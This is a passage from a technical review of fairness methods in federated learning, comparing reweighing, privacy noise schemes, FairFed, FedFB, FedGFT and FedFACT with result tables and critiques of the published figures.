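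| Method | ADS: accuracy | ADS: equal opportunity gap | ADS: average odds gap | MovieLens: accuracy | MovieLens: equal opportunity gap | MovieLens: average odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated training | 85.04% | 0.089 | 0.050 | 59.04% | 0.081 | 0.096 |
| DP-SGD only | 85.21% | 0.070 | 0.043 | 58.30% | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Reweighing, noise from each client | 83.52% | 0.036 | 0.033 | 58.47% | 0.042 | 0.052 |
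| Reweighing, noise from the servers | 83.57% | 0.018 | 0.027 | 58.52% | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| Group thresholds, noise from the servers | 85.17% | 0.008 | 0.005 | 58.46% | 0.006 | 0.014 |

On ADS, reweighing with noise added by the servers reduced the equal opportunity gap from 0.070 to 0.018 compared with DP-SGD alone. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points, probably because positive ratings are rare and balanced weights give them half the total weight. On MovieLens, the fair comparison is between the methods that use DP-SGD, and reweighing did not help. DP-SGD alone had smaller gaps than either form of reweighing.

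Separate thresholds for each group, which the same servers calculated after training, did best on both datasets. Using them requires knowing the person's group when the decision is made. Computing them took over two hours on ADS with three servers that follow the rules, and almost 14 days in the slowest version.

The comparison between the two kinds of noise is not entirely direct, because each client in this baseline also hid its group by randomised response, which means giving a false answer with a known probability. On ADS, noise from 109 clients at an ε of 1 has a standard deviation of only 15 ratings, while an average cell has about 6,500, so this noise is too small to explain why the equal opportunity gap was twice as large.

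With the usual form of this technique and an ε of 1, 27% of clients report the wrong group. In the MovieLens sample of 24 women and 51 men, 18 of the women and 14 of the men would, on average, report being women, so 44% of the clients reported as women would be men. Abay and colleagues' method, in which organisations report noisy counts for both groups, does not have this problem. The ADS result is therefore weak evidence of how their method would work among banks or hospitals. On MovieLens, the two kinds of noise gave almost identical gaps, which suggests that the exact weights mattered little there.

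### Protecting a rating or a person

PrivFairFL's privacy guarantee covers individual training examples rather than people, so its noise is scaled to hide a change of 1 in the totals. In ADS, each person contributes 240 ratings to the training data, all in the two cells for their group, so removing one person can change the totals by 240.

Protecting a whole person at an ε of 1 would require 240 times as much noise. The noise in each cell would have a standard deviation of about 340, or 5% of an average cell, if the servers added it once, and about 3,500, more than half of an average cell, if each of the 109 clients added it. Adding noise only once therefore helps much more when the guarantee has to cover people.

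Pentyala and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy or fairness when the servers added the noise and ε ranged from 0.25 to 50. We would expect this, because the noise protects only one rating and so can be small. Even at ε = 0.25, its standard deviation is less than 6 ratings. A project in which people contribute many records should state whether its guarantee covers one record or all of a person's records, because the same ε can mean very different protection.

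### Noise shared among the clients

SaFer-FL, which El Bacha and colleagues presented at a conference on statistical privacy in autumn 2026, avoids the need for several servers. It uses secure aggregation both for the counts and for training:

1. A trusted party gives each client a secret key and the server a key that can decrypt only sums.
2. Each client encrypts its four cell counts and a marker for whether the client belongs to the privileged group.
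3. The server decrypts the totals, computes a version of balanced weights and sends them to the clients.
4. In each round, the clients train with these weights, add a small share of noise to their model updates and encrypt them.
5. The server decrypts the sum of the updates.

The noise comes from a discrete version of the Laplace distribution, which produces only whole numbers and therefore works with the encryption. It can be split into any number of independent shares whose sum has exactly this distribution. With 75 clients and an ε of 1 for a count, about 99% of the shares would be zero. The shares don't protect clients on their own, so the method depends on the encryption. If half the clients drop out or reveal their shares to the server, only half the variance remains.

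El Bacha and colleagues assume that all clients are honest and that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn more from the data it receives. PrivFairFL does not rely on clients for its noise, but it needs servers that do not collude. SaFer-FL does not need the extra servers, but each client's computation grows with the square of the number of clients, which is manageable for dozens of clients but not for millions.

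In SaFer-FL's printed algorithm, clients add noise to their model updates but not to their counts. This reveals the exact totals and the exact number of clients in each group to the server, and contradicts the claim that the whole process is differentially private. The clients could fix this by each adding a share of noise to their counts. At an ε of 1 per record, the total noise in each cell would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, regardless of the number of clients.

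The printed algorithm adds noise to the updates with the stated ε in every round. Under the simplest accounting, 300 rounds with an ε of 1 give a total ε of 300, which is not a meaningful privacy guarantee.

The tests used a 75-person MovieLens sample with the same design as before, and COMPAS records divided among 20 artificial clients. The model was a logistic regression, and sex was the sensitive attribute. The average odds gap, which the paper calls the equalized odds gap, is the mean of the absolute differences in true and false positive rates.

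| Method | Accuracy: MovieLens | Accuracy: COMPAS | Average odds gap: MovieLens | Average odds gap: COMPAS | Equal opportunity gap: MovieLens | Equal opportunity gap: COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated training | 62.39% | 70.79% | 0.141 | 0.076 | 0.091 | 0.121 |
| PrivFairFL | 58.52% | – | 0.051 | – | 0.042 | – |
| SaFer-FL, no noise | 61.97% | 70.38% | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.025 |
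| SaFer-FL, ε = 10 | 61.18% | 69.38% | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 5 | 59.84% | 68.84% | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 1 | 58.84% | 67.98% | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.070 |

Without noise, SaFer-FL reduced the average odds gap by 90% on MovieLens and by about three quarters on COMPAS, while lowering accuracy by only 0.4 points on each. With more noise, accuracy fell steadily, but the gaps changed irregularly. On MovieLens, for example, the equal opportunity gap was smaller at an ε of 1 than at 5 or 10.

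This loss of accuracy comes from noise in the training, not in the weights. *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, by Wasif, Chen and colleagues, found that encryption and multiparty computation gave more even results than differential privacy when clients' data differed. The study compared performance between clients rather than between groups such as men and women, so the finding may not apply to group bias.

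### What could explain the improvement in SaFer-FL

El Bacha and colleagues argue that PrivFairFL's weights ignore differences in group size. They replace N in the balanced weights with a new constant, calculated by multiplying each group's number of records by the other group's share of clients and adding the two products. But as explained earlier, any such constant cancels in the printed algorithm, so something else must explain the smaller gaps.

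The choice of baselines partly explains this. The PrivFairFL figures are identical to those Pentyala and colleagues published for training with DP-SGD and an ε of 1, so the main comparison is between SaFer-FL without noise and PrivFairFL with noise. This difference in noise accounts for much of the difference in accuracy, and SaFer-FL's own results show that noise can change the gaps too. At an ε of 1, SaFer-FL's accuracy and average odds gap are close to PrivFairFL's, though its equal opportunity gap is much smaller.

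The baseline without reweighing also looks too biased. Its gaps of 0.141 and 0.091 match those Pentyala and colleagues report for a model trained on pooled data. Their federated model had gaps of 0.096 and 0.081. From 0.096, the reduction to 0.014 is still large, but smaller than the paper suggests.

Dividing by the sum of a batch's weights may itself have improved the results. The division removes any factor that all the weights in the batch share. On MovieLens, each client has data from only one sex, so this includes the extra weight that balanced weights give to the smaller group. The remaining weights only balance positive and negative labels within each sex. This is similar to FairBalance, which keeps the groups' relative sizes and had a smaller average odds difference than balanced weights in Yu and colleagues' tests on Adult.

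If the code did not divide by the sum of the weights, the constant would have an effect, but not the intended one. With 24 women and 51 men who all rate the same number of films, it would make every weight 44% as large as in PrivFairFL. This would be like cutting the learning rate by more than half, so the model might be less fully trained after 300 rounds, which alone can make the gaps smaller.

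The paper gives no margins of error, so chance is another possible explanation. If the 75 people rated as many films as the average MovieLens user, the margin for the equal opportunity gap would be at least 5 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a gap of 0.0003 from one of 0.03. The drop in the average odds gap from 0.141 to 0.014 is too large to dismiss as chance, but the differences between SaFer-FL's own settings could be due to it.

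To find out what caused the improvement, one could train the model once with each constant, keeping the random seeds, noise and division the same. If the loss is normalised as printed, the two models should be identical apart from rounding.

### Attacks that use fairness statistics

Clients may also share measures of bias, to report on the model or to adjust its training. These figures can help an attacker find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If the dataset covers only patients with one disease, knowing that someone's record is in it reveals their diagnosis.

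Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues, in *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework*, tested such an attack. The attacker can query the model and knows its equal opportunity difference or statistical parity difference. The attack has four steps:

1. Generate artificial training data with a level of bias that matches the published figure.
2. Train several "shadow" models on these data to imitate the real one.
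3. Record how the shadow models respond to examples that were in their training data and to examples that were not.
4. Train a classifier to recognise the difference, and apply it to the real model.

On Adult, the attack's accuracy rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to 63% when the shadow models' equal opportunity difference was close to the real model's. The paper gives the increase as about 19%, but it is 13 percentage points, or 26% in relative terms. The gain was smaller when statistical parity difference was used instead.

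An accuracy of 63% is still far from certain identification, and the fairness figure helps an attacker only if they also have access to the model. The experiment did not test cell counts or reweighing weights, but an attacker might use them in a similar way because they also describe the bias in the training data. However, global reweighing publishes them only once, while some other methods share fairness figures in every round.

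Bendoukha and colleagues also found that a client's influence on the shared model affects how exposed its data are. They trained a model with two clients whose updates had weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The model's confidence on a record was clearly related to whether the record was in the first client's training data, but its confidence on the second client's data was almost the same as on new data. Reweighing gives some records more influence, often those from small cells, which might make it easier to detect that they were used in training. The experiment did not test this either.

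The paper's defence is to encrypt both the model updates and the fairness figures. The server can combine them without decrypting them, and a set number of clients must cooperate to decrypt the result. With 100 clients, encryption increased the total running time for 300 rounds from 15,900 to 16,800 seconds. Decrypting one block of parameters with 20 clients requires about 12 megabytes of traffic (the paper's table says gigabytes, but its formula gives megabytes).

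The encryption also introduces small rounding errors, which Bendoukha and colleagues count as privacy noise. They estimate ε at about 5.5 to over 100 for a single aggregation. Even the lowest value allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 245, and the privacy loss grows over the rounds. The encryption prevents the server from reading the fairness figures, but the paper does not repeat the attack against the protected system, so the defence's effect on the attack's accuracy is unknown.

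## Changing the weights or the averaging during training

Local and global weights stay the same throughout training. If clients join or leave, the global weights no longer balance the data in use. Recomputing them fixes this. The weights also depend only on counts, so they do not change if the model still favours one group. Correcting that bias requires measuring it during training, then changing the weights, the loss function or the way the server averages the models.

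### Recomputing global weights

The simplest approach is to collect the counts again every few rounds. There seem to be no published tests of this, so its overhead has to be estimated from that of a single collection. Abay and colleagues put the extra communication for one collection at 1.5, presumably one exchange for the counts and half of one to send out the weights. With four counts and four weights per client, the traffic is negligible next to the model updates.

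Privacy is the larger problem. Suppose eight clients add their own noise, and the total ε over ten collections is limited to 0.4. Each collection can then use an ε of only 0.04, which raises the standard deviation of the noise in each cell's total from 10, with a single collection, to 100.

The server can avoid most of this by storing each client's noisy counts. When a client leaves, the server subtracts its counts from the totals, and when one joins, the server requests counts only from that client. Reusing the noisy counts causes no further privacy loss. A client has to report again only if its data have changed substantially.

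This does not work with secure aggregation, where the server has only the sum. When a client leaves, the server must repeat the whole collection, and comparing the exact sums from before and after can reveal that client's counts. For example, if the total number of accepted women falls from 500 to 478 when one bank leaves and nothing else changes, that bank had 22 accepted women.

It is better to compute the weights from all registered clients and update them only after lasting changes, not when the server merely picks different clients for a round. Recomputing them for each round's participants would treat those participants as one large client with local weights, and so leave the gap that comes from differences between rounds. With one client per round, this would be exactly local reweighing, which left 24 of the 36 points in the example with clients A and B. If some clients take part more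 often than others, their counts should have proportionally more influence on the totals.

### FairFed: changing each client's share in the average

FairFed, by Ezzeldin and colleagues, leaves the local weights alone and changes how the server averages the models. Each client starts with a share proportional to its number of records. In every round, the clients measure the bias of the shared model on their own data, using the equal opportunity difference or the statistical parity difference. If F is the global value and F_k the value at client k, the update is

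distance_k = |F − F_k|

new share_k = old share_k − β × (distance_k − average distance).

The setting β controls how fast the shares change. A client whose value is further than average from the global value gets a smaller share, and the others get larger shares. The changes add up to zero, so the shares still add up to 1.

In this invented round, the global equal opportunity difference is −0.10 and β is 1. The average distance is 0.08.

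| Client | Old share | Local value | Distance | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | −0.04 | 0.06 | 52% |
| Q | 30% | −0.12 | 0.02 | 36% |
| R | 20% | −0.26 | 0.16 | 12% |

Client Q gains the most weight, although the model is less biased at P, because the rule gives more weight to clients where the model's bias is close to its bias across the whole network. The method relies on local reweighing to reduce bias, and Ezzeldin and colleagues acknowledge that the averaging is not enough on its own.

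The rule also tends to penalise small clients, because their measurements are noisy. Suppose the model is equally fair everywhere and has a true positive rate of 70%. A client with 20 positive examples from each group will typically mismeasure the difference between the groups' rates by about 12 percentage points, while a client with 2,000 from each will be off by about 1. The small client therefore loses influence by chance, and the error largely persists because the client measures bias on the same records every round.

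As printed, the rule doesn't set a lower limit on a client's share either. If the distances stayed the same, client R's share would be −4% after three rounds, and the server would subtract R's model from the average. In the paper's example of very uneven clients, the smallest has 1.2% of the records, so with the default β of 1, a distance 1.2 points above average would reduce its share to zero in one round. An implementation should prevent shares from falling below zero.

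FairFed needs three secure sums per round instead of one. The first is for the global bias and accuracy, the second for the average distance, and the third for the weighted models. The server sees only these sums. Before training, FairFed also needs the overall share of records in each group, counting only records with positive labels if the target is equal opportunity.

The table gives equal opportunity differences from the same experiments as the earlier comparison of local and global weights. A small α means the data is distributed very unevenly across clients.

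| Dataset | α | Local weights | Global weights | FairFed with local weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | −0.065 | −0.030 | −0.017 |
| Adult | 0.2 | −0.042 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Adult | 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| COMPAS | 0.1 | −0.062 | −0.060 | −0.057 |
| COMPAS | 5,000 | −0.077 | −0.077 | −0.061 |

FairFed clearly improved on local weights only on Adult with uneven clients. Its accuracy there at α = 0.1 was 83.0%, compared with 83.4% for local weights. Its advantage over global weights was much smaller. According to the paper's text, FairFed reduced the difference by 93% on Adult and 50% on COMPAS at α = 0.1, but the reductions calculated from the tables are 90% and at most 43%. The 43% comes from a different local method. With reweighing, the reduction on COMPAS was 12%.

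FairFed reduced the equal opportunity difference from −0.062 to −0.050 on the census data divided by state, where local weights had not helped. On the hospital stress data, it brought the difference to 0.004, compared with −0.064 for local weights. Accuracy on the stress data fell from 56.7% to 55.6%, barely better than always predicting low stress.

A client with only one group cannot measure a difference between groups within its own data, so FairFed compares the client's accuracy with the global accuracy instead. In the test where every client had only women or only men, this reduced the equal opportunity difference by 27%, compared with 15% for global weights. The reason is not obvious, since a client with typical accuracy does not necessarily make the model fairer.

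FairFed was less reliable in tests by Wang and colleagues. With uneven clients on Adult, its accuracy averaged 67.9% and varied by about 19 points between runs, while local weights averaged 79.2%. On the CelebA photographs, the gap in true positive rates was 7.7 points with FairFed, 7.5 with no correction and 1.3 with local weights. FairFed probably ran without local reweighing there, which would confirm that changing the averaging does little by itself.

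### FedFB: adjusting the weights from measured losses

*Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (Zeng, Chen and Lee, 2021) adapts an existing method, FairBatch, to federated learning. The adapted version, FedFB, also weights examples by group and label, but adjusts the weights during training according to the model's errors.

The calculation uses the fact that errors determine a group's rate of positive predictions:

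positive predictions = base rate − share wrongly rejected + share wrongly accepted.

In the first section's example of 100 women and 100 men, this gives 0.40 − 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.34 for women and 0.60 − 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.60 for men. Because the value is higher for men, FedFB gives more weight to women with positive labels and men with negative labels, and less to the other two cells. With a step size of 0.1, the first update raises the first two cells' weights from 1 to 1.14 and lowers the other two from 1 to 0.86.

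This multiplies women's odds of a positive label by 1.33 and men's by 0.75. Kamiran–Calders weights would apply fixed factors of 1.5 and 0.67 from the start. FedFB keeps adjusting its weights until the measured gap closes. With two groups, however, every update is the same size, whether the gap is 26 points or 1, so the weights can overshoot and move back and forth.

The method can also target equal opportunity or average odds. In practice it measures the gap using a smooth training loss instead of a count of errors, so a measured gap of zero does not guarantee that the actual gap is zero.

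Clients send the server their models and the loss terms it needs to compute the gap. Ezzeldin and colleagues object that this reveals the model's performance on each group at each client. Secure aggregation can prevent this by giving the server only the totals, which are all it needs. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version that rounds each loss value to 10 bits. This limits how much information clients send but, unlike differential privacy, gives no formal guarantee.

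The FairFed paper compares FedFB with plain reweighing. At α = 0.1 on Adult, the equal opportunity difference was −0.019 with FedFB, close to FairFed's −0.017 and somewhat better than the −0.030 of global weights. FedFB's accuracy was 82.5%, about a point lower than with either kind of fixed weights. On COMPAS, FedFB did not improve on fixed weights. The paper reports the setting with the smallest difference for each method, which gave FedFB an advantage because it had 12 combinations of settings to choose from, while reweighing had three.

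Zeng and colleagues compared FedFB with local FairBatch, which each client runs on its own data. With two clients on Adult, the gap in positive predictions was 15.3 points without correction, 12.3 with local FairBatch and 2.8 with FedFB. On COMPAS, the gap was smaller with local FairBatch (5.9 points) than with FedFB (8.6).

On a bank marketing dataset, FedFB had a gap of zero and an accuracy of 88.3%, with almost no variation between runs. About 88.3% of the labels in that dataset are negative, so the model had probably learned to predict the negative label for everyone.

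Their theory gives a reason to coordinate the correction across clients. If the clients' group shares differ, then for some datasets, training with fairness constraints at each client cannot close the global gap, although training on the pooled data can. This agrees with the covariance formula for local weights.

### FedGFT: adding the global gap to the loss

Wang and colleagues' method, FedGFT, does not use weights. It adds a penalty for the global gap to the loss function, so training reduces the loss and the gap together. No client can see the global gap, so the method splits it into one contribution per client, as FairFed does:

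contribution = (men selected at the client / all the client's records) / overall share of men − the same expression for women.

The global gap is the average of these contributions, weighted by the clients' sizes. Suppose a model reproduces the labels of clients A and B. At A, it selects 60 men and 10 women out of 100 people, so A's contribution is 0.60 / 0.5 − 0.10 / 0.5 = 1.00. B's contribution is 0.08 / 0.5 − 0.22 / 0.5 = −0.28. The average is 0.36, which equals the pooled gap of 36 points.

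In each round, the clients send these contributions with their models, and the server sends back a factor based on the size and direction of the global gap. Each client then multiplies its own contribution by this factor and a penalty setting, and adds the result to its loss. If men are ahead overall, the penalty lowers men's scores and raises women's at every client. Clients with data from only one group can also take part. Training uses the model's scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions because a small change in the model usually changes no decisions, which gives the algorithm no direction in which to adjust the model.

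The method works for statistical parity and equal opportunity. It does not cover calibration, which measures whether people with the same prediction have the same chance of a positive label in both groups. This is because the denominators in that measure change with the model.

Wang and colleagues also give a theorem on when fair local results produce a fair global result. Under their condition, the global gap is zero for every combination of client sizes only if each client selects both groups at the same rate and this rate is the same at all clients. This is stricter than necessary. For example, if two branches each have equal numbers of men and women, and one approves 70% of both groups and the other 30%, the global gap is zero whatever the branches' sizes. The correct condition is that no client has a gap and any two clients have either the same selection rate or the same mix of groups.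 When clients meet this only approximately, the α + β limit described earlier applies.

The next table compares local weights with FedGFT, which Wang and colleagues trained separately for each measure. Gaps are in percentage points, and the clients are the "uneven" and "similar" ones from their earlier results.

| Dataset and attribute | Clients | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
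|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | Uneven | 2.0 → 0.8 | 5.2 → 0.9 | 79.2% → 80.0% |
| Adult, race | Similar | 2.9 → 0.6 | 6.5 → 0.2 | 81.1% → 81.0% |
| COMPAS, sex | Uneven | 3.4 → 1.0 | 2.9 → 1.3 | 57.4% → 56.7% |
| COMPAS, sex | Similar | 5.8 → 1.3 | 5.0 → 1.1 | 66.4% → 65.2% |
| CelebA, sex | Uneven | 13.7 → 8.1 | 1.3 → 1.7 | 91.9% → 88.9% |
| CelebA, sex | Similar | 13.8 → 6.4 | 0.2 → 0.3 | 91.9% → 90.8% |

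On Adult and COMPAS, FedGFT reduced both gaps much further than local weights did, with little change in accuracy. Global weights would hardly differ from local weights when clients are similar, so FedGFT's improvement in that case must come from measuring the model's predictions instead of only balancing the labels. On CelebA, FedGFT reduced the gap in positive predictions by making the model worse at recognising smiles, which is a doubtful gain if the men and women in the photographs smile at different rates.

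The main objection to FedGFT is that it controls only the global gap. Like global weights, it corrects in the same direction at every client, so it can put the other group at a disadvantage at some clients. It also requires choosing a penalty setting. In tests on COMPAS, a higher penalty reduced bias further and lowered accuracy slightly, while the amount of local training per round made little difference.

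Two newer methods also penalise unfairness during training and try to limit the extra communication. *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking* (Rychener, Kuhn and Hu, 2025) describes a method that keeps a running estimate of the global penalty. *Group Fair Federated Learning via Stochastic Kernel Regularization* (Arif et al., 2025) describes a version that needs fewer communication rounds.

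### Importance weights for noisy devices

A model can also treat groups differently because some clients have worse equipment. Selialia, Chandio and Anwar (2024), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Devices*, added random noise to some clients' images to imitate cheap cameras. Their groups are image classes, such as types of clothing, and they measure the gap between the highest and lowest class true positive rates at each client.

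Kamiran–Calders weights cannot help with this problem. When the groups are the labels, each group has only one label, so there is no dependence that weights could remove.

The method has four steps:

1. Each client estimates how likely its images are to belong to each class and sends the averages to the server once, with noise for privacy.
2. The server combines these averages and returns them to the clients, which use them to calculate a starting weight for each class.
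3. In every round, each client increases the weights of classes with large losses.
4. A penalty on large model parameters keeps the weights' effect from fading, and a threshold limits how far the best class may decline.

The third step multiplies each weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size. If two classes started with equal weights and had constant losses of 2.0 and 0.5, an η of 0.02 would give the higher-loss class 3.3 times the weight of the other after 40 rounds. The printed algorithm has a minus sign in the exponent, which would instead reduce the relative weight of classes with higher losses. The formula in the text has the correct sign.

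On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the true positive rate at the clients with noisy images rose from 40% to 66% for the worst class and from 95% to 96% for the best. But on a dataset of digits, the gap between the best and worst classes at one client with clean images stayed at 39 points, although both classes improved. Selialia and colleagues did not compare their method with reweighing or test it on groups such as men and women, so it is mainly relevant when poor data quality, not a difference in base rates, causes the bias.

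### FedFACT: separate limits for global and local gaps

*FedFACT* (2025) lets the user set one limit for the global gap and another for the gap at each client. While a gap exceeds its limit, the method increases the penalty for mistakes that widen it. Clients send their contributions to the global gap, as in FedGFT, but keep the calculations for their local gaps to themselves. One version works during training and doesn't need group membership when making decisions, while the other adjusts a finished model and does need it.

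The table shows results for statistical parity with uneven clients, averaged over five runs. The local gap is the largest at any client.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: global gap | Adult: local gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: global gap | COMPAS: local gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.5% | 0.177 | 0.231 | 69.7% | 0.277 | 0.359 |
| FairFed | 80.7% | 0.098 | 0.143 | 59.4% | 0.101 | 0.102 |
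| FedFB | 81.9% | 0.075 | 0.117 | 58.1% | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| FedFACT, during training | 82.0% | 0.001 | 0.040 | 61.2% | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| FedFACT, after training | 82.7% | 0.013 | 0.027 | 67.3% | 0.014 | 0.064 |

FedFACT did better than both older methods, but its paper does not compare it with plain reweighing. An indirect comparison through FairFed would be unreliable. On COMPAS, FairFed lost 10 points of accuracy in the FedFACT paper but only 0.2 points in the most uneven setting of its own paper, where it targeted equal opportunity instead.

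The limits are not guaranteed to hold on new data. They were at most 1 percentage point, yet the largest local gap on COMPAS was 6 to 7 points with only two clients. Deviations are likely to be larger in networks with many small clients, because each client has fewer records for estimating its gap.

### Choosing between fixed weights and an adaptive method

A sensible start is three training runs: one without weights, one with local weights and one with global weights. Fixed weights have no settings to tune, and a reviewer can check them against the counts. If they reduce the gap enough, an adaptive method may not be worth its extra settings and repeated measurements. Fixed weights are most likely to be enough when clients have similar data and the aim is to reduce the gap in positive predictions.

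If the remaining gap is too large, the reason for it should guide the choice:

- **Clients often join or leave.** Local weights are simplest. Global weights also work if the server stores each client's noisy counts.
- **The labels are reliable and true positive rates matter most.** FedFB and FedGFT can target these rates directly. FedGFT has the stronger results against local weights, though not against global ones.
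- **Many clients have only one group.** Global weights or FedGFT are suitable, because neither needs a gap within each client.
- **Clients want to use different methods.** FairFed allows this, but it needs clients large enough to measure their own bias.
- **Each site has to meet its own limit.** FedFACT is designed for this, but the version that adjusts a finished model needs each person's group at the moment of decision.

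Adaptive methods still need counts. FairFed, FedFB and FedGFT all use overall group totals to calculate the global gap, and these totals also become outdated when clients change. Because the methods take measurements throughout training, a strict privacy guarantee is harder to keep than with a single collection.

If positive cases really are more common in one group than another, an adaptive method that closes the gap in positive predictions more fully than fixed weights do may also miss more cases.

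A fair comparison uses the same data splits for every method and, where possible, tries the same number of settings for each. An adaptive method is worth adopting only if it beats the better of the two fixed weightings by clearly more than the variation between runs.
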